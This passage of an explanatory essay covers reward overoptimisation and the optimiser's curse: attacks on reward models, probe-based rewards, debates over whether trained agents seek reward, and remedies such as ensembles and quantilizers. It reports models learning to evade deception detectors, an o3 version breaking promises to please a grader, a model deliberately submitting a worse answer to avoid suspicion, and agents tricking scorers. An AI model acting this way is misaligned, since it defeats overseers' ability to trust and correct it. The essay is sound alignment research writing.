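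Correcting for one surface feature may lead a policy to exploit others. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that policies trained with a length correction are most likely to turn to flattery and a confident tone. It also cites two methods that made scores depend less on length but lowered overall accuracy. They more than doubled the failure rate on questions where annotators preferred the longer answer, because length was partly a real sign of quality there and removing it discarded information. In the 2024 study of direct training on preferences, a length correction didn't prevent the eventual decline and may have made it worse.

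Other overrated inputs are unlike any natural text. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find them. They rewarded it for responses that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. More than 80 per cent of its attacks succeeded against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the target rated it above an ordinary response but independent judges did not. The responses were so poor that a person would easily have rejected them.

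The same team compared this search with ordinary training, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model as the standard. On new questions, every attack scored above average on the target model but in the worst few per cent on the gold model. When the team trained an ordinary policy for three times as long as was best for its quality, only 1.3 per cent of its responses met both conditions. Even very large reward models therefore badly overrate some text, and a search designed to find such text usually will, but ordinary training seldom produced it. Most of the decline in quality during ordinary training probably comes from less extreme errors.

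### Using a network's internal features as the reward

The closest tests of Sören Mind's proposal reward a policy for changing a probe's reading of a high-level feature inside a network. A probe is a small model trained to detect the feature from the network's activations. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a language model states as fact. They worked with Google's open 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3.

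A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first searched the web and labelled the claims in Gemma's responses as supported or not. The researchers trained one set of probes to find claims that were probably false. When these probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes graded the retraction or correction. The training reward was this grade multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic.

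After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Ten points of this reduction came from the trained policy making fewer false claims. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 from inserting them into the text as Gemma wrote it, which made later claims more accurate. Insertion achieved about 25 points even with the untrained model, so much of its effect didn't depend on training. The trained model made as many claims as before, about 63 per response, so it hadn't reduced its errors just by making fewer claims.

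The probes' readings stayed useful under this much optimisation. The share of successful corrections rose during training, and choosing the best of up to 256 corrections by probe score raised it further, with no sign of a peak. The probes could still have overestimated quality, because a probe's score can rise faster than the quality it measures. Gemini supplied both the probes' training labels and the final grades, so an error it shared with the probes could go unnoticed, although the team checked samples by hand. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might teach the model to evade the probes.

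The design also prevented the new model from evading the probes by changing its own activations. During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text, so the new model could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote. Goodfire's summary for general readers, *Features as Rewards*, says that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. But the experiment doesn't really compare the two, because a change in the new model's own representations earned no reward. It does show that those representations stayed fairly stable, since the probes worked just as well on the new model's activations. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

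A much smaller experiment had the opposite outcome. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to combine given numbers into a target, a task where a program can check every answer exactly. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, a probe on the model's activations scored the correct one higher about 98 per cent of the time. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 per cent.

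When the same probe was used as the reward in training, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points from one starting policy and by 22 from another. V therefore fell below its starting level, a drop measured without a gold model. The policy had learned habits of style that used to accompany correct answers. Best-of-16 chose among ordinary solutions, which the probe scored reliably, while training could keep moving the policy towards solutions that the probe scored wrongly. When Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the exact check, accuracy did not collapse, because a wrong answer then received little or no reward, whatever its probe score.

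The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Goodfire used a far larger model, a more elaborate probe, a frozen copy, and extra scores for legibility and relevance. The students used a simple linear probe and tested it as a reward only on the smallest model.

Training against probes that detect deception has also given mixed results. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) trained models against such detectors on coding tasks where a model can cheat by writing the test answers into its code. Some models stayed honest, while others learned to deceive without triggering the detector. An earlier FAR.AI study, *Avoiding AI Deception*, reports that training led to honesty when the detector caught a high share of lies, when a strong KL penalty kept the model close to an honest original, and when the model learned from responses that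 its current policy had not written. Each of these conditions makes it harder for training to find a lie that the detector misses.

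## Whether a trained agent searches for high scores

When training or best-of-n pushes a language model towards text that a reward model overrates, the language model doesn't have to want a high score. Yudkowsky's curse, however, concerns an agent that looks for states with high U. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a series of essays in 2022 that trained agents need not be like that. The argument has three premises:

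1. Training an agent on a reward does not make it pursue that reward.
2. An agent whose values influence its decisions need not search for inputs that fool its own evaluator.
3. An agent that foresees being fooled has reason, by its own lights, to avoid such inputs.

### What a reward does during training

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press adjusts the robot's network so that the computation that led to the action becomes more likely in similar situations. That computation was about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the robot's tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to go and press it, because training has never strengthened a decision aimed at the button. By Turner's definition, a reward optimiser would reliably choose getting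 the reward with the task unfinished over getting the task finished with no reward.

One objection to Turner is that training selects for agents that get a high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes with it. If a robot is rewarded only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. This supports Turner, because an agent can get a high reward in training without seeking reward, but it doesn't rule out an agent that does.

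Turner limits the claim to methods such as policy gradients, which adjust a policy directly. A reply under *When is reward ever the optimization target* says that the claim fails even for these methods, because training can produce a network that itself learns while carrying out a task (meta-learning). Such a network could plausibly learn to look for whatever brings reward. Turner has also conceded that language models are trained on text about rewards and grading before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may already be there for training to strengthen. Turner now regards the matter as an empirical question.

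### Values that guide a search

Turner illustrates the second premise with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. He would behave the same way at first in either case. But if he cares about ratings, he finds mistakes in her judgment as he gets cleverer. Eventually he discovers that writing strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted would get a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. If he cares about working hard, he has no reason to do this, because it involves no work.

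Both boys evaluate plans, but one uses his evaluations to choose between the plans that occur to him, while the other aims to find the plan with the highest evaluation. Choosing between a few plans still produces some overestimation. Turner accepts this, but thinks such small errors seldom lead to disaster.

Turner also argues that imprecise values can still be useful. A pupil who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will both do well at school. His wish for his brother to be happy is surely imperfect. If optimisation magnified every imperfection, a much more intelligent Turner would create a future his brother would bitterly regret, which Turner finds unbelievable.

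In the same essay, Turner describes a raffle with one book, worth 10, and many widgets, worth 1 each. The chooser estimates each prize's value, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for the widgets. With 10 widgets, the highest widget estimate averages about 7, and the book usually wins. With 1,000, it averages about 14, and the chooser nearly always takes a widget. Turner responds that someone who knows this wouldn't choose a future for his brother by rating a vast number of plans and taking the top one.

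The brother example rests on introspection, which is weak evidence about what a far more intelligent person would do. It also doesn't show how much of the protection comes from caring about the brother and how much from considering few plans.

The third premise explains why a more capable agent might still limit its search. Suppose an agent wants to make diamonds and could either improve its manufacturing or imagine a superintelligence that would talk it into a worthless plan. It can predict that imagining the superintelligence would produce few diamonds, so it works on its manufacturing. A reader of Turner's essays made the same point about an evaluator asked to rate the plan "search very widely and do whatever I rate highest". An evaluator that knows it makes mistakes should rate that plan low.

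### Three places for the proxy

How far Turner's argument limits the curse depends on what the proxy does in the system.

**The agent maximises U over plans.** The care home's program works this way, and Turner agrees that the curse applies fully to it. The curse applies whether U is a separate network or part of the agent, and whether or not the agent can tamper with it. Turner adds that simple goals don't help, because a powerful search for the plan that a grader rates highest for picking five flowers would also find ways to fool the grader. This is consistent with Sören Mind's emphasis on high-level features, since a flower is itself a high-level feature if a person or a network has to recognise it. Turner makes an exception for a grader that gives full marks to one exact plan and zero to everything else. Such a grader is safe to maximise, but it is useful only to designers who already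 know what the agent should do.

**An external U shapes a policy during training.** RLHF works this way, and Turner's criticism of agents that pursue a grader's output is not directed at it. The trained policy may not be searching for high U scores. But if it happens to produce a response that U overrates, training makes similar responses more likely. Best-of-n also favours such responses, whether or not the policy is searching for them. The curse therefore applies to the policy and the selection process together, which is enough to explain why the gold scores of optimised policies rose and then fell.

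The policy's goal still matters, because training can reinforce only the errors that the policy encounters, while a policy that aimed for a high U could search for them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) predicts that a system is more likely to exploit a helper network if the helper supplies the system's training signal, or if the system understands its own situation. The risk is lower if the system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, as when the helper only inspects the system for signs of hidden goals. Selection against U stops when training stops, unless the policy has learned to pursue U itself.

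**The agent has learned values and no separate scoring step.** Turner recommends this arrangement. In the care home, the program would act to keep the residents well because training had made their health a factor in its decisions. It might misjudge a particular evening, but it wouldn't search for evenings it would misjudge.

The program's values could still differ from V. If it cares only about the residents' health, it may sacrifice their companionship for small gains in health without being mistaken about anything. Likewise, the agent that gave up all beauty for happiness had an estimate that was exactly right in the state it chose. Foreseeing its own errors does not protect an agent against this, because the choice is not an error by the agent's own values.

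One of Turner's critics concludes that the difference between the arrangements disappears once the people are counted as part of the system, because people try to give the agent their values while the agent looks for outcomes that its own values rate highly, including some that people would hate. Turner answers that a child who prefers mocha to his parent's latte isn't searching for drinks the parent dislikes. Another participant defends Turner by pointing out that an agent built to maximise a grader's output wants to fool the grader even if its designers have built exactly the agent they intended. The critic replies that if everything had gone to plan, the grader would have no errors to exploit.

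Turner's arrangement is less demanding, however, because learned values only have to be good enough in the situations the agent meets and for the plans it seriously considers, while a grader has to be right about every plan the search can reach. This advantage shrinks as the agent considers more plans.

### Whether capable planning brings the search back

Critics also argue that an agent can't be very capable without a wide search. If it has to do something nobody has done before, it can't copy existing behaviour, and it may have no true reward to learn from while it plans. It then has to compare predicted outcomes using a learned estimate of their value. The robot planners that exploited their world models chose actions this way.

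In the comments on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, one critic said that researchers would have to find a way to get the benefits of planning without its dangers. Turner replied that the problem comes from making a grader's output the goal, not from planning itself. But Turner didn't claim to have a way to get the benefits of search without the risks, and agreed that an agent with bad values would be deadly.

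The third premise also assumes that the agent can tell which inputs would fool it. Another commenter imagined the boy who wants to work hard reading some popular neuroscience and making the fatal mistake of asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner accepted the example and answered that such an agent makes mistakes without seeking them out. Not seeking out mistakes lowers the risk, but how much depends on how well the agent knows its own errors. The Bayesian correction has the same weakness.

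Turner also concedes that one part of an agent may fool another, which in people is called motivated reasoning. For example, someone who wants a gold-plated laptop might dwell on how buying it would help the economy, so that the plan appeals to their concern for others. Turner predicts that a sufficiently intelligent agent would settle such internal conflicts.

### Must safety properties withstand adversarial pressure?

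A long exchange on the forum LessWrong discussed the same disagreement in terms of safety engineering. The person who started it doubted that an AI system's safety properties need to withstand adversarial pressure. Their reasoning was that if a system is trying to break its own safety properties, the designers have already made a serious mistake, and that there is no "malicious ghost" looking for weaknesses.

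One participant answered that the pressure towards high scores comes from the agent's planner. An agent's value network might be trained to recognise diamonds but also give a high value to "liemonds", fakes that are much easier to make. A planner that looks for the highest value will discover liemonds, and the agent will make them in huge quantities. This requires no malice, because the agent rates the plan as excellent. Its ability to foresee its own mistakes doesn't help, because it doesn't count making liemonds as a mistake.

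The participant who defended Turner's view replied that making liemonds takes different steps from making diamonds. Training strengthened lines of thought that led to diamonds, so the agent would have no particular reason to think of liemonds. The defender compared this with using an unreliable classifier to choose pictures of faces. A search over all possible images will find nonsense that the classifier scores highly. But if a network that generates realistic faces produces 10,000 pictures, the ones the classifier scores highest will almost certainly be faces. The critic was not persuaded, arguing that an intelligent planner is good at finding unusual solutions and that an enormous score would make liemonds hard to overlook.

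So the disagreement is largely about how the agent generates plans. If the planner proposes only plans like those that worked in training, it chooses much as best-of-n does on ordinary evenings, and the network's score is about as reliable as usual. If it can invent completely new kinds of plan, its planning is closer to a free search. Inventiveness is one of the main things people want from a capable agent, which supports the critics' view, though an agent could invent new methods without giving equal attention to every possible loophole.

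The word "adversarial" causes part of the confusion. Another commenter pointed out that the requirement is often just that strong selection for high U should still produce high V. That requirement can matter even if nobody is trying to lower V.

### Models that reason about their graders

Recent experiments bear mainly on the first premise. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied versions of o3 saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model's written reasoning mentioned grading and oversight more often as training continued, in tests of both ability and alignment. It included speculation about hidden tests, and the model sometimes searched its files for a grader. The share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for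 alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although its training had included no alignment tests. Longer reasoning didn't explain the trend, since reasoning about oversight increased in one environment while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

These results show that reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward in a language model, as Turner came to suspect, but not that those thoughts control what the model does. In one test, reasoning about oversight increased while the rate of misconduct ended close to where it started.

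Written reasoning is also an unreliable measure, because a model can act on a belief without stating it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and observed how the models acted. They trained two copies of each model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a task it could finish only by using a restricted tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

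| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The influence of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The models also increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership on coding style, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. In a separate comparison, the grader's preferences shifted the responses of a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

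This is strong evidence against the first premise as a general claim about language models. The late version of o3 usually gave up the task when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents said its developers wanted the task finished. That comes close to Turner's own test for a reward optimiser. But the experiment doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. It also doesn't show that the model would search for errors in the grader, because the model only had to follow a preference it had read about.

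The tested versions of o3 had no safety training, which may matter a good deal. A commenter on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* noticed that the released o3 scored lower there than two other versions, and tentatively attributed this to safety training. In Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, the effect was uneven. Between the late version and the released model, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples in a test about falsifying logs, and misconduct in that test fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In a test about an impossible coding task, reasoning about oversight fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

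Other developers' models also show awareness of grading. According to a summary of the o3 study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor reading the model's activations detected awareness of grading in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. The summary notes that such awareness is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour. It adds that the system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5, describes the model increasingly tracking whether it can exploit its environment for reward, which can affect what it does. Anthropic's Claude Mythos once got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. It was reasoning about a possible check on its work and was not simply maximising its measured score.

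METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found similar behaviour outside controlled experiments. According to its June 2026 progress report, agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents in a security evaluation worked together for days to trick its scorer into accepting cheats. An agent that tries to appear successful is closer to the boy who cares about his mother's ratings than to the one who cares about work. But an agent that badly wants to finish a task might also study how people will judge the result, so behaviour alone doesn't show which boy it resembles.

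These results suggest that the second arrangement can turn into the first. A policy shaped by an external U may learn to predict what U rewards and choose its actions accordingly, in which case selection for high scores continues after training ends. Højmark and colleagues think this can depend on context, so the same model might try to please the user in an ordinary chat and reason about graders in a coding task that resembles its training. None of these results tests whether an agent with good learned values would avoid fooling itself.

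## What reduces the overestimation

Designers can correct the proxy, limit the agent's search, or make the agent treat its own estimate as uncertain. Ranking by posterior mean and conservative Q-learning correct the estimate, but they rely on designers knowing roughly where the errors are large. When a search finds errors nobody knew about, designers need other ways to detect them or limit the damage.

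### Several networks instead of one

The care home's engineers could train five networks on the same ratings, each from different random starting parameters, and compare the scores U₁ to U₅ for every plan. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining such scores:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement

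Researchers repeated OpenAI's gold-model experiment with ensembles of five small reward models. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent over a single reward model. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels, the improvement reached about 75 per cent. With those labels, the gold score still declined when they averaged the ensemble's scores, but not when they used two more cautious rules for combining them. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

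The results were less favourable with human preference data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared ensembles whose members shared their pretraining (the initial training on general text) with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the unoptimised model's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 per cent for one with separate pretraining.

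Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. Lists made up about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant, but about half of the assistant's answers after it was trained against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded general quality, and lost many of their numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. The members all scored these changes as improvements, so the errors could not be detected by looking for disagreement between them.

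Network i's error can be written as S + Eᵢ, where S is common to all the networks and Eᵢ is specific to that network. Averaging the networks' scores reduces the contribution of the Eᵢ but not S. The variance of the scores across networks depends only on the Eᵢ, so a penalty on disagreement is unaffected by S. If S has a variance of 3 and each Eᵢ a variance of 1, averaging five networks reduces the total error variance from 4 to 3.2, and no number of networks can reduce it below 3. In the care home, all five networks may give a high score to a room at 40 degrees because of a shared error.

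*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) considers policies trained with a KL penalty on the mean of n independently drawn reward models. It proves that as n grows, the true reward of such a policy approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the models that could be drawn, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. The errors eventually cancel out if that average equals the true reward V, but if it is biased, the policy is optimised for the biased average. The guarantee is also weak when the KL penalty is small. With scores between −1 and 1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the worst-case constant in the bound is about five billion.

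Disagreement between reward models is more useful for detecting strange inputs than for adjusting every score. Bukharin and colleagues measured it for two models, giving extra weight to a low score from the second. The measure's correlation with gold score was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses that an attacker had optimised to make the models disagree. Penalising all disagreement therefore adds noise to choices between ordinary responses.

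### Training the proxy on its own mistakes

Bukharin and colleagues also used their attacks for adversarial training. They paired each overrated response with an ordinary one marked as better, added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before, although their best quality rose only slightly. The procedure took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Adding many more pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike. The method finds an error only if a second reward model disagrees with the first, so it misses errors that both share.

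A proxy that resists one attack can still be vulnerable to another. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training, then edited poor responses for up to 512 steps until the poor ones outscored the good ones.

| Attack on the reward model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
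| Simple edits to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word swaps guided by the gradient | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Word swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |

The training had included the first two kinds of edit but not the third. Swaps proposed by a language model still nearly always succeeded, though they took an average of 83 edits instead of 49. Making errors harder to find can be enough to help in practice. Policies trained on the more robust reward model stayed closer to their starting point. When they were trained with the stronger of two KL penalties, an AI judge preferred their answers in 46 per cent of comparisons, against 40 per cent for policies trained on the ordinary reward model.

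In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one network to exploit a reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise the exploits from the reward model's activations. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. But exploits also spread between domains, as when a policy trained to game coding tasks began to flatter users.

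*HARVE* (2026) edits the reward model without retraining it. Many reward models calculate the score as w · h, where h is the list of final activations and w is a list of weights. HARVE compares good responses with matched responses that exploit the reward model, finds the directions in which their activations differ, and removes the part of w that lies along those directions. This made eight reward models more robust and preserved their general ability. But HARVE can only remove directions that appear in the examples. If a real feature overlaps with one of those directions, as happens in superposition, the edit may also make the score less sensitive to that feature.

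### Fresh labels where the search has been

Engineers can also let the agent optimise for a while, collect new ratings of what it produces, retrain the proxy and repeat. The proxy's training data then includes the kinds of state that the agent reached.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, using a gold model to label responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. The gap between the proxy and gold scores generally shrank with each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was also reliable, while policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover.

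New labels help only if the labeller notices the error. Nurses who overlook a sedated resident on a recording will confirm the network's mistake, and more rounds of labelling will reinforce it. Relabelling also requires the agent to produce some bad states first. That does little harm when the states are paragraphs of text, but it can be unacceptable in a care home, where they affect residents, unless the nurses can judge a plan accurately before the program carries it out.

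### Quantilizers

Designers can instead leave the proxy's errors in place and limit how strongly the agent selects for them. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which starts from a trusted distribution P, such as the plans that experienced staff would come up with. It ranks those plans by their proxy score U and keeps the top ones until their total probability is q, such as a few per cent. It then draws one of them at random in proportion to P.

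Let c(a) be the hidden cost of plan a, which is never negative and which the proxy may miss completely. The quantilizer chooses each plan it keeps with probability P(a)/q and never chooses the others. Its expected cost is therefore

Σ over kept plans of (P(a)/q) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ over all plans of P(a) · c(a).

The inequality holds because adding back the discarded plans can only add cost. The right-hand side is 1/q times the expected cost under P, so with q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times that of drawing a plan from P without using the scores. If one staff plan in a million would kill a resident, the quantilizer chooses such a plan on average at most once in 10,000 evenings. Over a year, the risk rises from at most 0.04 per cent to at most 3.7 per cent.

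The proof requires no assumptions about U, so the bound holds even if the network gives its highest scores to the most harmful plans. Unlike a KL penalty, the quantilizer thus protects against heavy-tailed errors. Best-of-n has a similar bound, because the harm from the winner can't exceed the total harm from all n draws. Best-of-100 has the same worst-case bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

The bound is useful only if serious harm is very rare under P. If one staff plan in 100 is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose a disaster every time. Quantilizing decisions separately also weakens the bound. If the program quantilizes the menu and then the medicine round, each with q = 0.01, it can make a particular combination 10,000 times as likely as it is under P. The program should therefore quantilize plans for the whole evening.

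There is also no safe general rule for choosing q. In the earlier example, where V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the top third of plans by score have an average V of about 0.74, but the top 1 per cent average only 0.59. If the errors were normally distributed instead, a smaller q would give a higher average V.

### Stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric account of when to stop optimising. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Together, the possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's total reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

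An agent that starts inside the solid and climbs as steeply as possible moves straight in the proxy's direction until it hits a face. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° from the proxy's, the true reward also rises until that point. The agent then has to move along the face, which may take it away from the true reward's direction even though the proxy reward is still rising.

Suppose the designers know that the true reward's direction is at most an angle θ from the proxy's. If the agent's next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, it makes an angle of φ + θ with the true one in the worst case. The step is safe if this sum is below 90°, or equivalently if cos φ > sin θ. The proxy reward gained per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so the agent can check this condition without knowing the true reward.

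If θ is 30°, for example, the agent should stop when the proxy reward rises less than half as fast as it would in the proxy's own direction. A step at 70° to the proxy direction still raises the proxy reward at 34 per cent of the full rate, but it may be at 100° to the true direction and so lower the true reward.

In simulations of small artificial environments, the true reward ended below its peak in 19.3 per cent of experiments without early stopping and in none with it. Early stopping also lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment, because it ends training as soon as any reward function within the angle θ of the proxy could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising.

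If the designers choose too small a θ, early stopping may give no protection. When the proxy is a neural network, they would struggle to justify any particular θ, because the right value depends on the proxy's errors in every state the agent could reach.

### Penalising unfamiliar states instead of unfamiliar actions

The usual KL penalty compares the new policy's actions with those of a base policy. *Correlated Proxies* recommends comparing the two policies' occupancy, which is how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. Suppose the staff leave the garden door open all evening on one evening in 1,000. A program that opens it every evening, and otherwise does what the staff would do with the door open, takes only one unusual action per evening. If the evening has 1,000 steps, the KL penalty averages only 0.007 per step. But the program's occupancy is very different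 from the staff's, because it spends nearly the whole evening in states they rarely visit.

The paper also replaces KL divergence with χ² divergence, which is the sum of (m − m₀)²/m₀ over all states and actions. Here m₀ is the occupancy of the base policy and m is the occupancy of the new one. In the garden-door example, the χ² divergence is about 999.

This helps because it limits how much the average error can rise. The change in the average of the error X is the sum of (m − m₀) · X. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of X under the base policy times the square root of the χ² divergence. If the network's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points on ordinary evenings and the χ² divergence is at most 1, the average error can rise by at most 5 points. Engineers can estimate this standard deviation from ordinary evenings, unlike Karwowski and colleagues'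 angle θ, although rare large errors may be missing from their sample.

The χ² penalty is also large for policies that exploit heavy tails. The policy that picked an output with an error above 1,000 one time in 100 had a KL divergence of only 0.17 but a χ² divergence of about 500,000.

*Correlated Proxies* reports tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and RLHF. In all four, penalising divergence from the base policy's occupancy led to a higher true reward than penalising divergence from its actions, and the χ² version was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. However, the method trains another network to estimate the divergence, and a policy might exploit that network's errors too. A strict penalty also keeps the agent away from good states that the base policy never visits.

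### An agent that is unsure what people value

An agent could treat U as an uncertain estimate and avoid plans whose value it is unsure of. Yudkowsky argues that this protection can disappear as the agent learns. The argument involves three quantities: the true value V, a formal target T that the designers have told the agent to estimate, and the agent's current estimate U. In the care home, T might be the rating that the nurses would give after watching a recording of the evening. The overestimate then has two parts:

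U − V = (U − T) + (T − V).

As the program learns to predict the nurses' ratings, U approaches T, and the first part shrinks. Learning more about T does not reduce the second part, which comes from a mistake in the definition. If the nurses would give a high rating to a recording of sedated, smiling residents, a program that predicts their ratings perfectly will also rate sedation highly, with no uncertainty.

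In Yudkowsky's example, the designers define human values in terms of the human brain. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's objections as evidence about its target, T. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out that, under the definition, people most want heroin. When people shout at it to stop, it learns nothing new about T and carries on. Its earlier caution protected people only because it happened to be unsure about the plans on which T was wrong.

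An agent can choose a badly overrated plan even if it is suitably unsure about most such plans. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is badly overrated, and the agent is suitably unsure about 99 per cent of those. Then one plan in 100,000 is badly overrated without the agent being suitably unsure about it. A search through 1,000 plans has a 1 per cent chance of including such a plan, but a search through a million will almost certainly include several. If one of them has the highest score, the agent chooses it.

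In the reward-model experiments, a gold model corresponds to T, so the improvements from ensembles and relabelling mostly concern the gap between U and T. Liu and colleagues found policies that had learned to fool the gold judge itself. That problem was a gap between T and V, which a more accurate copy of the judge would not have removed.

The best reply is that designers can give the agent a range of candidates that includes something close to V, instead of a single fixed T, and have it treat people's objections as evidence about which is right. Yudkowsky answers that if no evidence can settle the agent's doubts, objections won't influence it either, and that an agent cautious enough to be safe might never act. Its programmers would then be tempted to exempt cases that seem safe, and the search would find the flaws in those exemptions.

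That dilemma is less severe when doing nothing new is acceptable. The care home's program could carry out the staff's usual plan unless every serious candidate for V rated a change as an improvement. It would miss some improvements, but it could still act. Also, although the argument shows that some errors would survive, a search won't necessarily reach them. In the example above, a search through 1,000 plans usually doesn't.

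The reply still depends on the candidates including something close to V, and on the agent letting people correct it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists corrigibility, which means allowing or even helping with such corrections, as an open problem, because an agent pursuing a goal usually has a reason to resist changes to that goal.

### What each remedy gives up

The table compares some of the remedies in the earlier Gaussian case, where true values have a variance of 1 and errors a variance of 4. The middle column gives the average V of the chosen plan when the errors are independent noise. In the last column, one plan in 10,000 is worth −10, but every network scores it 20, higher than any ordinary plan. In the retraining rows, adversarial training or new labels have corrected nine-tenths of these mistakes.

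| Method | Noise only | Noise and a rare shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One network, best of 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.36 |
| One network, best of a million | 2.18 | −10 |
| Mean of five networks, best of 1,000 | 2.41 | 1.23 |
| Mean of five networks, best of a million | 3.63 | −10 |
| Retrained network, best of 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.34 |
| Retrained network, best of a million | 2.18 | −10 |
| One network, quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1.19 | 1.08 |
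| Mean of five networks, quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.87 |

Averaging is the best remedy in the table for noise, since it raises V and its only drawback is the extra computing time. Limiting the search loses value without any benefit when the error is noise. Posterior means also suit this kind of error.

Averaging gives no protection when a wide search can find a mistake that all the networks share. Retraining works well for the smaller search, but a search through a million plans still finds one of the remaining mistakes. The quantilizer loses little because it chooses a bad plan only 1 per cent of the time, however many plans the program could consider. Early stopping and the occupancy penalty also suit errors found by search, and they too give up value by holding the agent back when going further would have been safe.

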